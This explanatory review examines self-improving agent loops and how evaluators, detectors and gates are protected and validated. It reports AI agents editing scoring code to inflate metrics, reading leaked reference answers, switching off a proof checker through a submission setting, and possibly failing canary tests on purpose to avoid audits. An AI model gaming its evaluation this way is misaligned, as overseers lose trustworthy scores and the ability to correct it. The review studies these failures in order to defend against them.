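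The unscripted agents are more relevant to improvement loops. Their prompt asked them to improve the metric and did not mention tampering. They edited the evaluator in half of the episodes. The logs show no access to the test data during training, though Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their logging can miss some reads.

The figure of one half needs explaining. It is the same for both language models and for both arrangements in which the scoring code was open. The study ran two types of unscripted agent, called "naive" and "instruction", in equal numbers, and it pools their results. If one type edited the evaluator every time and the other never did, the pooled rate would be exactly 50%. If instead each episode had an even chance, 240 episodes would split exactly in half only about 5% of the time. (That calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the reported 0.5 is exact, while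 the abstract says "approximately".)

Atinafu and Cohen don't break down the rates by agent type, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. This matters for applying the result elsewhere. If one type always edits its evaluator and the other never does, the 50% rate reflects which agents the study included, and adding a third type that never edits would lower it to 33%. The useful finding would then be that a difference in how people set up an agent can decide whether it edits its evaluator, and the next step would be to identify that difference.

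The definition of an attempt is also broad, covering any proposed or applied edit to the evaluation script and any other edit that changes how the program computes or reports the metric. It would count an agent that repaired a crash in the script, or one that rewrote the wrong file because it failed to follow instructions. Models this small could plausibly make that mistake.

Mistakes probably do not explain all the edits to the scoring code. Atinafu and Cohen report that in the arrangements with open scoring code, the reported metric was often well above the trusted one. Harmless repairs would leave the two equal, and random damage should lower the reported metric at least as often as raise it. So some of the edits inflated the score, whatever their cause. The paper charts the inflation but does not state what share of the edits caused it.

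The control group cannot show whether the detectors distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones, because its agent made no edits. The detectors never flagged this agent for tampering in 960 episodes. In 11 of the 240 episodes with everything open, its reported metric still differed from the trusted one, and Atinafu and Cohen sensibly classed these as inconclusive. An agent that fixed a real bug in the scoring script would have been a harder test, because it would have shown how the detectors treat an honest improvement.

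### What locking changed

Protecting the scoring code cut the unscripted agents' success rate from 50% to zero. This result is partly true by construction. Under the lock, the program computes the metric with the clean outside copy and replaces the agent's reported number with the result, so the two cannot differ. The experiment confirms that the protection worked as intended in all of these episodes, but it does not show how agents respond to being locked out.

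The paper is inconsistent on that second question. Its abstract says that locking eliminated *attempts* to tamper with the evaluator, but the results section reports only that *successes* fell to zero. Under the lock, the agent can still edit its own copy of the script, but those edits are ignored when the score is computed. Such an edit still fits the definition of an attempt, so unless the agents behaved differently under the lock, they presumably kept making attempts.

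That would slow an improvement loop even if no false score got through, because the agent would spend time on the evaluator instead of the system. Much more capable agents can spend a lot of time this way. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had also collaborated on large projects to find general-purpose cheats and extract information about their scorer.

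Locking also slowed the experiments. Protecting the scoring code raised median runtime by about 25–31% for the unscripted agents, while blocking only access to the test data raised it by a few per cent. Both protections together added about 2% for the control agent, which edited nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the gap to the extra rounds of evaluation and trusted checking that active agents set off. These were short jobs on small models, so the percentage may be different in a loop where running the system takes hours and scoring it takes seconds.

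Atinafu and Cohen measured compromises, attempts, inflation and runtime. They did not set out to measure whether agents trained more accurate models under the lock, so their study supports locking as a way to get a trustworthy score but does not show whether locking also speeds up improvement. A trustworthy score is reason enough to lock the scoring code. With the code open, half of the episodes had scores that could not be trusted, and no one could have told which half from the reported metrics alone.

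How much a lock achieves also depends on what it covers. In the RewardHackingAgents experiments, the trusted code runs the trained model on the test data and computes the metric from the results, so the metric does not depend on a report from the agent. The hallucination check in DGM relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote. Locking the checking functions would have made no difference, because the winning version had not changed them. The experimenters would have had to record tool use themselves, in code the agent could not rewrite.

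## How is a fixed diagnostic layer built and protected?

A lock protects only what it covers, so anyone building a fixed diagnostic layer has to know what each detector reads and who can write to it. Nakajima describes his detectors, thresholds and gates in enough detail for readers to check both for one working loop.

### Five kinds of failure

His taxonomy has five categories, each tied to what the author model may edit.

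| Category | What went wrong | What the author may edit |
|---|---|---|
| scoring-error | The search did not return the evidence | nothing |
| retrieval-signal-gap | The search ranked the evidence too low | nothing |
| assembly-crowding | The evidence ranked well, but the code selected other passages | search scores or passage selection |
| budget-truncation | The evidence ranked well, but there was no room for it | search scores or passage selection |
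| assemble-internal | The evidence reached the reader, which still answered wrongly | the reader's instructions |

The loop counts the failures on its 50 working questions and starts with the largest category that an edit can reach. It moves to the next category when it has accepted a change or used up its attempts, and it stops when none is left.

The taxonomy belongs to the task, so a new task needs a new one. Nakajima also connected the loop to a program that turns questions into database queries, which fails in other ways, for instance by joining the wrong tables. This exposed four places where supposedly general code still assumed the first task. In one of them, the gate used the old task's categories to decide whether the targeted failure had become rarer, so it could not have judged a repair to any other task. (The second task produced no evidence of improvement, because the model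 already scored near the maximum.)

### One wrong answer, step by step

A question goes to the detectors only after the judge has marked its answer wrong. The benchmark supplies the messages that contain the evidence. The search stage supplies a ranking, and the selection stage records which messages it passed to the reader and why it dropped others. A message counts as well ranked if it is in the top 20. The detectors then calculate

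coverage = (well-ranked evidence messages that reached the reader) / (all well-ranked evidence messages)

and compare it with a floor of 0.5.

The paper does not trace a single question through these conditions, so this example is invented. A user asks how many concerts they went to this spring. The right answer is three, and each concert is mentioned in a different conversation. The search ranks the three messages 2nd, 6th and 17th, and all three reach the reader, but the reader answers "two". All the evidence is well ranked and coverage is 3/3, so the failure is assemble-internal and the author model may edit the reader's instructions.

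If only the first message fits, and the selection stage records that it dropped the other two for lack of space, coverage is 1/3, which is below the floor. The failure is budget-truncation, which requires a truncated context, well-ranked evidence, and at least one evidence message recorded as dropped for lack of space. If the search had ranked all three messages below 20th, the failure would be a retrieval-signal-gap and the loop would draft nothing.

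The diagnosis is less clear when the selection stage drops only the 17th-ranked message. Coverage is then 2/3, which meets the floor, but a well-ranked message is still missing for lack of space. The conditions for both assemble-internal and budget-truncation hold, and the paper does not specify which takes precedence. The choice matters because better instructions cannot help a reader count three concerts when it is given only two.

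The two thresholds are part of the instrument, just as the code is. Nakajima warns that moving the limit of 20 by a few positions can change a borderline failure's category.

### The gates

A candidate change has to pass four tests, in this order:

1. **Static check.** A program inspects the code without running it. It allows only approved imports and the expected inputs and outputs. An edit to the reader's instructions may change existing entries but not create new ones, and may add at most 2,000 characters.
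2. **Sandbox.** The loop runs the candidate in isolation and discards it if it fails.
3. **Working questions.** On the 50 questions that prompted the change, the targeted category must shrink and overall accuracy must not fall.
4. **Held-out questions.** The loop measures accuracy on 100 other questions with the candidate installed, removes only that candidate, and measures again. It keeps the candidate if accuracy with it is at least as high as without it.

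Of the 44 candidates in the five runs, one failed the static check, 27 failed on the working questions and two failed on the held-out questions. The sandbox stopped none. Changes to search scores fared worst on the working questions, where nine of the 13 failed. The worst of all the rejected candidates cut accuracy on questions spanning several conversations by 46 percentage points.

Under these rules, the loop can accept a change that moves a failure to another category without fixing it, even though the optimiser cannot edit the detectors. Suppose a passage ranks 15th and there is no room for it. If a change to the search scores pushes it down to 25th and the detectors use the new ranking, the failure moves from budget-truncation to retrieval-signal-gap. The targeted category shrinks and accuracy stays the same, so the candidate passes on the working questions and needs only a tie on the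 held-out questions to be accepted. Nakajima reports no such case. The gate in Self-Harness would reject this candidate because it requires the number of tasks passed to increase on at least one of the two sets.

A gate can also reject good changes by testing the wrong thing. At one point Nakajima's loop installed new reader instructions in a copy of the assistant that the evaluation never used. All of these edits scored zero improvement, and he could easily have concluded that no instruction would help. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey and design framework, describes a system that guards against this by checking that new code runs on the failures it is supposed to fix.

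### Why diagnosis and correctness are separate

The detectors use the locations of the evidence but not the reference answers. The judge uses the reference answers and is not given the failure categories. If a detector mislabels a failure, the loop may work on the wrong part of the assistant, but the error cannot cause the judge to mark a wrong answer as right, so it cannot inflate the held-out score.

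The separation works in only one direction, because a faulty judge affects the diagnosis as well as the score. The detectors run only on answers that the judge rejected, so when it rejects a correct answer, they diagnose a failure that didn't happen. If the reader had been given the evidence, they will attribute the failure to the reader.

The judge must also stay the same between runs, but file permissions cannot stop a provider from updating a hosted model. Nakajima uses the benchmark's own judge, the 6 August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for all five runs. Specifying a dated version prevents the provider from substituting a newer model under the same name, though the verdicts may still vary slightly from call to call.

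The detectors rely on a record of where the evidence is, so they work only on a benchmark that includes one. They could not diagnose a failure in a conversation with a real user, where nobody has marked the relevant messages.

### Results of the five runs

Accuracy on the held-out questions rose in all five runs.

| Before | After | Change | Newly right | Newly wrong | Changes accepted | p-value |
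|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 88% | +10 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 74% | 82% | +8 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 77% | 83% | +6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 71% | 76% | +5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 78% | 79% | +1 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which considers only the questions whose result changed. If the new version were no better or worse than the old one, each of those results would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. In the second run 12 results changed, ten of them for the better, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is

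p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 0.039

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to choose zero, one and two questions out of twelve.

Two runs have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. But running five tests makes a false positive more likely, and under the standard correction (a threshold of 0.01) only the first run remains significant. Its p-value also doesn't account for the four changes the loop accepted in turn on the same 100 questions. In the last run, the loop kept accepting changes after the gains had stopped.

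Across the five runs, 43 answers became right and 13 became wrong, but all the runs drew on the same pool of 500 questions, so some questions may count more than once. Nakajima therefore relies mainly on the consistent direction of the results. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last gate rejects candidates that lower accuracy on the same questions he reports. But the gate had little effect, rejecting nothing in three of the runs, including the two with the largest gains. The loop probably improved this assistant by a few points on this benchmark.

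### What the runs did not test

Nakajima kept the taxonomy fixed in every run, so these results don't test his rule that the loop may not rewrite it. The rule rests on a design argument. To test it, someone could give a second group of loops write access to the detectors and score both groups with the same locked judge. Because the judge doesn't use the categories, any difference in accuracy would show how much harm misdirected repairs do.

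He also did not compare the system with a version that has no diagnosis step, in which the author model would get the failed questions but no categories or limits on where to edit. He calls this the main open question. The two versions might differ little on reader failures, since the author model sees the failed questions either way. Twelve of the 13 changes to search scores failed, which is consistent with the idea that edits help only when they match the main category of failure. But, as he points out, writing a good ranking function may simply be harder than adding sentences to an instruction.

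Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both author and reader, so it might have written instructions that suited the reader even without a diagnosis. To check this, Nakajima repeated the five runs with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as author. Haiku's changes produced gains of 11, 9 and 6 points in three runs, where Sonnet's had produced 10, 8 and 5. In the other two runs, none of Haiku's changes passed the gates. The gains therefore do not depend entirely on a model writing instructions for itself. However, Haiku received the same diagnoses, so this check does not show whether the diagnoses helped.

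Self-Harness offers some evidence that a loop can work without a predefined list of failure categories. It groups failures anew each round by what the official checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what kind of behaviour it was. Zhang and colleagues tested the loop with three models on three benchmarks, and all nine combinations improved on both the working and the held-out tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the three models' held-out pass rates rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, from 23.8% to 38.1% and from 42.9% to 57.1%.

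Those percentages are consistent with 21 held-out tasks run twice, so the largest gain amounts to nine more successful runs out of 42. The gate also used these tasks, which makes the gains somewhat optimistic. Even so, the loop improved its agents while changing its categories every round. The categories were not used to decide which changes to keep, so a bad grouping could waste a round but could not get a useless edit accepted. A fixed taxonomy therefore matters most in a loop like Nakajima's, where a shrinking category is one of the conditions for accepting an edit.

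### Limiting what the optimiser may edit

Zhang and colleagues limit edits to declared parts of the harness. They also require each proposal to come with a record of which failure the edit targets, which part it changes, what effect it should have and what it might break. If the surrounding program enforces the limit, the optimiser cannot directly edit the checker, the tasks or the acceptance rule. A model can ignore a limit that appears only in a prompt.

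Limiting what an optimiser can edit does not control what the edited part does when it runs. An optimiser that can edit only an agent's instructions could still tell the agent to search the disk for the test files, and an agent with a command line might find them. The edited part may also write the log that a detector reads, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Nakajima's reader is safer in this respect because it has no tools and can only return text, though that text can still get an undeserved score from the judge.

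Limiting what an optimiser can edit need not reduce accuracy much. Shah and Kathrotia started from a 142-line harness that solved two of 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks. An optimiser free to rewrite all four of its modules at once raised this to 17. Another, which edited one module at a time with a gate after each edit, reached 16 and used about a tenth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task. But the second optimiser also had a cap on token use and four times as many trial runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the edit limit. Both versions had an external grader, so the experiment did not test the effect of giving an optimiser access to the evaluator.

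### Separate permissions

In L3M, the harness that agents can extend, each agent has a grant, a record of what it may read, write, run and contact. A parent agent or a human writes the grant. Eisenach and colleagues proved in Lean that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's and that no agent can issue a grant to itself. If someone else holds the specification and the evaluation criteria under a separate grant, an optimiser cannot edit them or give itself permission to do so later.

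One example is an agent that improves the standing instructions of two reviewing agents. It reads their logs, summarises their mistakes and drafts new instructions on its own branch of the repository. No agent can be granted permission to publish instructions that others will use, so a human reads the changes and decides whether to publish them.

L3M does not stop a human from giving the optimiser write access to the evaluator, which removes the protection. Its proofs cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the whole runtime is safe but say they have not proved it. Permissions also do not guarantee that a permitted change is good. For theorems, L3M's tools work out from each headline proof which assumptions it relies on, so people can see if a new assumption has been added to make the proof easier. Someone still has to read the theorem to check that it states the right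 property.

Restricting agents reduces how much they can accomplish. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks with three attempts at each. Agents solved 41.7% with a command line, but 27.0% when every tool had to be either reversible or limited in advance in what it could reach. This drop applies to ordinary work, since these agents were not improving a system. An improvement loop that denies agents only write access to the evaluator should lose much less performance, because few useful repairs to the system require changing its tests.

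### Clean copies, hashes and logs

Scoring from a clean copy, as in RewardHackingAgents, stops edits to the scoring code from affecting the score but does not hide the answers. Shah and Kathrotia report that coding agents often look through a project's version history for a human developer's eventual fix, so in their own experiment they graded outside the workspace and also deleted the history.

A submission can also change how a clean scorer works. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean. The scorer rebuilt the whole project from scratch in a separate environment, but still gave full marks to an invalid proof because the submission included a setting that switched off Lean's final check. In other tasks, they found scorers that load the agent's file in a format that can execute code on loading, such as Python's pickle. A scorer should therefore accept only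 the data it needs and take all settings from its own copy.

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. L3M uses hashes to control build scripts, which agents may edit but only a human may approve. The approval records a hash of the script, the files it names for inclusion and the scripts its commands call. If any of them changes, L3M will not run the script until a human approves it again. The same method would protect a scoring script from unnoticed edits between approval and use, as long as the optimiser cannot also replace the stored hash.

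Shah and Kathrotia list a changed checksum as a warning sign in the logs, which reveals tampering only after it has happened. Comparing hashes before each run can stop tampered files from being used. In both cases, a matching hash shows only that the listed files are unchanged, so a scoring script with a bug still passes. A judge hosted by another company provides no file to hash. Nakajima relies on a dated version name, which depends on the provider's promise not to change the model behind it.

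Append-only logs protect the record of what happened. In L3M, only the harness can write an agent's log, and it stores each entry before starting the action that the entry authorises, so the agent cannot erase evidence afterwards. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of commercial coding harnesses in which agents could alter or delete their own local logs. However, a log does not prevent tampering, and somebody has to read it.

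A log also preserves only what someone decided to record. Nakajima built his loop on software that keeps every diagnosis, gate result and decision as a permanent event. But for held-out accuracy, two early runs saved only the total change and not the individual results, so nobody can now determine which answers those runs improved. He fixed this before the five runs in the table.

### Checking the path from behaviour to score

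These protections can each work and still leave a gap between them. BenchShield, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, follows the whole path from what an agent can see to the score it receives. It divides a run into stages (setup, the agent's work, handover, scoring, collecting the score, and release of logs or feedback) and applies seven conditions:

- the agent cannot see protected material, such as answers;
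- it cannot write to anything that belongs to the scorer;
- only declared files pass from the agent to the scorer;
- the recorded score comes from the scorer;
- a crash, timeout or malformed result never counts as success;
- logs, feedback and leftover files do not leak protected material or contaminate later runs;
- an accepted result means what the task intended.

The first six conditions concern the infrastructure, and BenchShield includes a small formal model of them. A model checker searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks a condition. It also confirms that an honest agent can still finish, because a boundary that blocked everyone would be safe but useless. These results hold for the model, but a real container might behave differently, so BenchShield also records events during each run and checks them against the same rules.

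To find out which protections matter most, Zheng and colleagues took 419 known exploits from 178 task packages and, for each common isolation measure, assessed which exploits it would have prevented on its own.

| Measure | Share of exposed packages it would have closed |
|---|---|
| Scoring in a separate environment | 82–95% for each of the first four conditions |
| Hiding the scorer's files until scoring | most of what a separate environment closes for visible answers |
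| Running the agent without administrator rights | about half for seeing answers and for writing to the scorer |
| Making task files read-only | a third for writing to the scorer |
| Restricting low-level system operations | 2% |
| Blocking the network | 2% |

The order depends on the collection. Most of these exploits used files already on the machine, so blocking the network prevented few of them. Blocking it would matter more for a benchmark whose answers are online.

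During runs, BenchShield must distinguish an agent that used a weakness from one that worked near it without using it. It reached a verdict in 126 of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It did not certify any of the 60 runs that replayed an exploit, but it wrongly flagged three honest agents and reached no verdict in ten other honest runs on vulnerable tasks. The exploits were already known, so the test is little guide to how BenchShield would handle new kinds. BenchShield also works only on tasks in one evaluation platform's format, and builders of an improvement loop would have to declare which failure reports the optimiser should receive.

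None of the isolation measures closed any route through the fifth or seventh condition. A scorer that treats its own crash as a pass will still do so on another machine, so someone has to correct its code. For the seventh condition, BenchShield uses language models as auditors to judge whether a result means what the task intended. Their labels can flag a run but cannot alter the recorded events.

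## How is the instrument checked before it is fixed?

Permissions, clean copies and hashes preserve an instrument as it is, including its mistakes. A faulty instrument used once gives one wrong number. In an improvement loop, the same fault in every round influences which change the loop keeps, and a write lock stops the optimiser from repairing it. People therefore have to look for faults before they lock the instrument.

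### Two loops that followed a mistake

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one task, a program converted human reviewers' feedback into reference labels. If a record lacked a particular string, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. As a result, an agreement without compulsory tax clauses entered the test data as compliant.

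The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the label was wrong, so the judge marked the answer as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at reviewing contracts. Locking the labels would have preserved the error, because it did not come from tampering.

In the second case, the system being improved was itself a judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. The metric was mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. One candidate replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no ratings, and the code that read its output silently filled in a 3 each time. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate accepted the candidate.

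A script that always answers 3 can score better than a judge on this metric, because the metric favours ratings near the middle. Suppose the reference ratings for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The judge has ranked the programs perfectly, but its average error is 1. The script's average error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the gutted prompt, although a later table counts the incident among the automatic gates' rejections. The paper is a field report by one engineer on private systems, so outsiders cannot check the account. Still, both mechanisms are easy to follow, and someone could have exposed them with simple tests, by comparing a few labels with the reviewers' comments and scoring a deliberately useless judge before starting the loop.

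### Agreement with people

The most direct check is to compare the instrument's labels with labels from people. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* for MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways groups of cooperating language-model agents fail. Three annotators labelled five records of the agents' work in each of three rounds, discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions between rounds. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds.

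Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

The correction for chance matters most when failures are rare. Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the taxonomy. The model matched the human labels 94% of the time, found 77% of the failures people had marked, and was right about 83% of the failures it reported. These figures imply that people marked a failure in about 16% of the decisions, so an annotator that never reported a failure would have matched the human labels about 84% of the time, with a kappa of zero. For the model, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is about 0.745, which gives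 a kappa of 0.76, close to the 0.77 in the paper.

The kappa of 0.88 comes from people who had worked out the definitions together. Kappa was 0.79 when annotators applied the taxonomy to two systems not used to develop it, which is a better guide to how the taxonomy would perform on a new system.

Agreement has been much lower for other taxonomies. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of only 0.398 on one stage of failure. If experts disagree this much, no detector can agree closely with all of them, and the category needs a clearer definition before anyone automates its detection.

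Agreement can also vary between categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested whether off-the-shelf models could label whole conversations between agents. The models sometimes identified broad categories but did poorly on specific ones, especially when they had to decide which turn caused a failure or whether a later turn repaired it. In *MAESTRO* (2026), one judge model classified a failed run as an empty answer and another classified it as a factual error. A loop that chooses its edits by category could attempt a different repair depending on the judge. Each category that leads to a different edit therefore needs its own kappa, in addition to any figure for the whole taxonomy.

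This check should use different labels from those used to tune the detector. Wahi's code-rating judge matched 80% of the reference ratings on the small subset used for tuning, but only 51.9% on all 54 code directories. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against their ratings had labelled the other 39, so the lower figure mostly measures agreement between two models.

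### What a detector's errors do to the count

Kappa combines missed failures and false alarms, which affect a loop differently. A detector's sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of failure-free runs it does not flag.

One way to measure both is to plant known faults alongside harmless changes that look similar, as Wang and colleagues did for their tampering auditor. The same method would work on the judge in Nakajima's loop, which may favour confident answers. Someone could rewrite wrong answers to sound confident and right answers to sound hesitant, then see which the judge accepts.

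Suppose a detector has roughly the tampering auditor's error rates, a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.94, and the failure truly occurs in 10% of runs. Then

reported rate = 0.75 × 0.10 + (1 − 0.94) × 0.90 = 0.075 + 0.054 = 12.9%

In 1,000 runs, the detector finds 75 of the 100 real failures and adds 54 false alarms. Only 75 of its 129 alarms, or 58%, are right. The same detector gives very different results as failures become rarer:

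| True failure rate | Reported rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.8% | 76% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 58% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 40% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 11% |
| 0% | 6.0% | 0% |

When 20% of runs actually fail, the missed failures and false alarms almost cancel, so someone who compared only the number of alarms with the number of failures would think the detector was nearly perfect. As the loop repairs real failures, a growing share of the remaining alarms is false. When only 1% of runs fail, about eight in nine alarms are false, and an optimiser that receives them will spend most of its effort on runs in which nothing went wrong.

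If the error rates are known, the first equation can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.129 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.069/0.69, which recovers the 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores from language-model judges. The correction adjusts the total but does not identify which alarms are false.

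The correction also needs good estimates of the error rates. Suppose the specificity of 0.94 came from 50 failure-free runs, three of which set off an alarm. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.83 to 0.99. Even if the sensitivity were known exactly, a reported rate of 12.9% would be compatible with a true rate from zero to 16%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a detector only slightly better than guessing.

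*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry this uncertainty through to the result. Its researchers used a model to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. They estimated the model's sensitivity from 70 known cases (61 right) and its specificity from 94 (91 right), then repeatedly resampled those counts to obtain confidence intervals for the corrected rates. The known cases included no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so they had to assume that the model's error rates were the same on those pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

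An improvement loop makes a similar assumption when it compares an old version of the system with a new one. If the instrument's error rates stay the same, the reported change is 0.69 times the true change. A real fall in failures from 10% to 5% appears as a fall from 12.9% to 9.5%, so the loop underestimates the gain but gets its direction right. If optimisation changes the instrument's error rates, the loop can get even the direction wrong.

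### Runs with no fault to find

A detector's measured specificity depends heavily on which failure-free runs it is tested on. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the logs of a simple board game and asked them which of four guards to switch on. Each guard was a piece of code that repaired, annotated or blocked moves. One blocked violations of an unnamed "special rule". The experimenters included such violations in one set of logs and kept them out of the others, for which the correct response was to switch on no guards.

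| What the logs contained | Runs in which a model switched on the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Real violations, marked illegal | 60 of 60 |
| Legal moves with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves, with a square repeated in some games | 15 of 60 |

In the 15 runs, the models cited violations that had not happened. They treated moving to the same square twice as a violation, although the logs marked every move as legal. Real board games have rules about repetition and occupied squares. When the experimenters planted patterns that resembled no such rule, such as several moves in the same column, no model switched on the guard in any of 180 runs.

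These models would have had a specificity of 100% if tested only on the featureless logs, but on the logs with repeated squares it was 75%. A useful set of failure-free runs therefore has to include harmless things that look like failures. Pairing planted faults with harmless changes serves the same purpose.

The average hides large differences between the models. GLM-5.1 made 11 of the 15 false reports, one in each of 11 runs out of 12, while two other models made none. The check therefore has to use the model that will do the diagnosing in the loop.

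Two small changes to the prompt each reduced the false reports to 0 of 60. One removed the suggestion that the games had failed, and the other added a sentence stating that the list of rules was complete. The second result somewhat supports giving a model a closed taxonomy, but the list in this experiment really was complete. A model told that an incomplete taxonomy is complete might overlook a new kind of failure.

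Neutral wording was not enough to prevent the unnecessary guard once Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a loop that could add guards but never remove them. They found the guard in one of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth, although every prompt included the current guards' perfect score. The guard changed no outcome, so it passed a gate that accepted anything no worse than before.

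The experimenters then required the model to name a game with a real failure that the new guard would fix, and had a program confirm the failure. Under that rule, the loop never adopted the unnecessary guard, and in all 60 runs it still adopted both guards that the logs justified. The rule works only if a validated detector outside the optimiser can reliably confirm failures.

### Can the evidence support a diagnosis?

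A detector can also pass a planted-fault test because the test reveals the answer. Zhu and Chang (2026) describe how this happened to them in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*. They planted faults in the components of a simulated agent (not a language model) that makes decisions as demand and stock levels change. They compared two algorithms for tracing a fault from summary records of the agent's behaviour. One searched for the set of components with the lowest total weight that could explain every discrepancy, and the other used a quick approximation.

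The researchers had expected the exact search to do better, but both algorithms chose the same components in all 12 cases and found the planted fault in nine. An audit then showed that some of the rules for turning records into evidence had named the faulty components outright. With those rules removed, the algorithms still found the fault in eight of nine cases, because each of the strongest probes altered a single component and then produced evidence naming that component. There was nothing left for an algorithm to work out in any of the nine cases, so although both algorithms were correct, the comparison did not show which was better at diagnosis.

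Zhu and Chang recommend checking whether more than one diagnosis is still possible after drawing all the forced conclusions. If only one remains in every case, a high success rate is no evidence that the detector can diagnose anything.

Wahi found a different leak by accident. One of 47 contract cases had a faulty reference answer, which required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The agent could not have reached that answer by reading the contract honestly, yet it passed all 47 cases because it had found files from earlier evaluations that contained the reference answers. Without those files or any tools, it scored 68.1%.

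Wahi now plants impossible cases, called canaries, and a perfect score triggers an audit before the loop accepts anything. Wahi acknowledges that an agent could evade this check by deliberately failing the canary. A canary's label is also deliberately wrong, so an optimiser that receives the canary as a failure to repair could damage the system, as happened with the tax label. Canaries therefore belong among the cases that the optimiser never sees.

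Even when nothing leaks, there may be too little evidence for a diagnosis. Zhu and Chang's revised procedure examines a component only if the agent has used it at least 12 times in at least 14 of 15 batches of runs. Both the fault-free reference runs and the current runs must meet this standard, in the same batches. Otherwise the procedure returns no diagnosis. Of the 72 combinations of component and demand level, 55 had enough evidence in the reference runs, and 54 of those also had enough in the current runs.

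They then tested 20 components without planted faults and got no stable false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were p, the probability of seeing none in 20 independent tests would be (1 − p)²⁰. That equals 5% when p is 0.139, so the result rules out rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 tests without a false alarm.

Sensitivity depended on how much of the agent's activity a fault affected. With faults placed at random, detections rose from 0 to 54 out of 54 as the affected share increased. A large fault in a part that the agent rarely used left almost no trace. A sensitivity measured on planted faults therefore applies only to faults that affect the system about as much as the planted ones did. (The study used a single simulated agent, and it did not test whether the revised procedure identifies the right component.)

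### Measuring the noise

Measuring how much a score varies by chance requires running the unchanged system several times on the same questions. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. If the variation is roughly normal, two runs of the same system will differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in 20.

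Nakajima inferred his estimate of two to four points from how much the starting scores differed between runs, not from a test like this. His five main runs used different questions, and some sets are harder than others. With 100 questions and an accuracy of about 76%, the random choice of questions alone gives a standard deviation of about 4 points. He proposes measuring the noise directly by repeating the evaluation on the same questions three times before and after a change. This requires new calls to the model, because replaying stored responses reproduces the same answers.

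Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged evaluation usually changed the result by at most one case. But most of those evaluations had fewer than 20 cases, so one case was worth more than 5 percentage points.

The gate itself can be tested by submitting a change that does nothing. On Nakajima's held-out questions, an empty change would pass at least half the time, because noise is as likely to favour the new version as the old one and a tie counts as a pass. Something close to this happened in his least successful run, where the gate accepted a change that made five answers newly right and five newly wrong. Candidates also have to pass on the working questions first, but noise affects that test too.

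### Checking Nakajima's detectors

Nakajima's detectors mislabelled some badly ranked evidence because of a bug in how they read the selection stage's records. If the search ranked a piece of evidence very low, for example 126th, the selection stage could still reach it while working down the list and record that there was no room for it. Because of that record, the detector classified the failure as budget-truncation instead of retrieval-signal-gap.

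Someone could have found this bug with a planted fault, by placing the evidence at rank 126 in a test record and checking which category the detector assigned. Repeated runs would not have revealed it, because the detector would have returned the same category every time. Nakajima fixed the bug by requiring evidence to be well ranked before a failure can count as budget-truncation.

The repair made the label depend on the definition of "well ranked", which is the top 20. He warns that a slightly different limit can move borderline failures to another category. Since the loop records the rankings, anyone with the logs could recompute the labels for limits of 15 or 25 without running the model again. A change in which category is largest would matter most, because that category determines what the loop tries to repair first.

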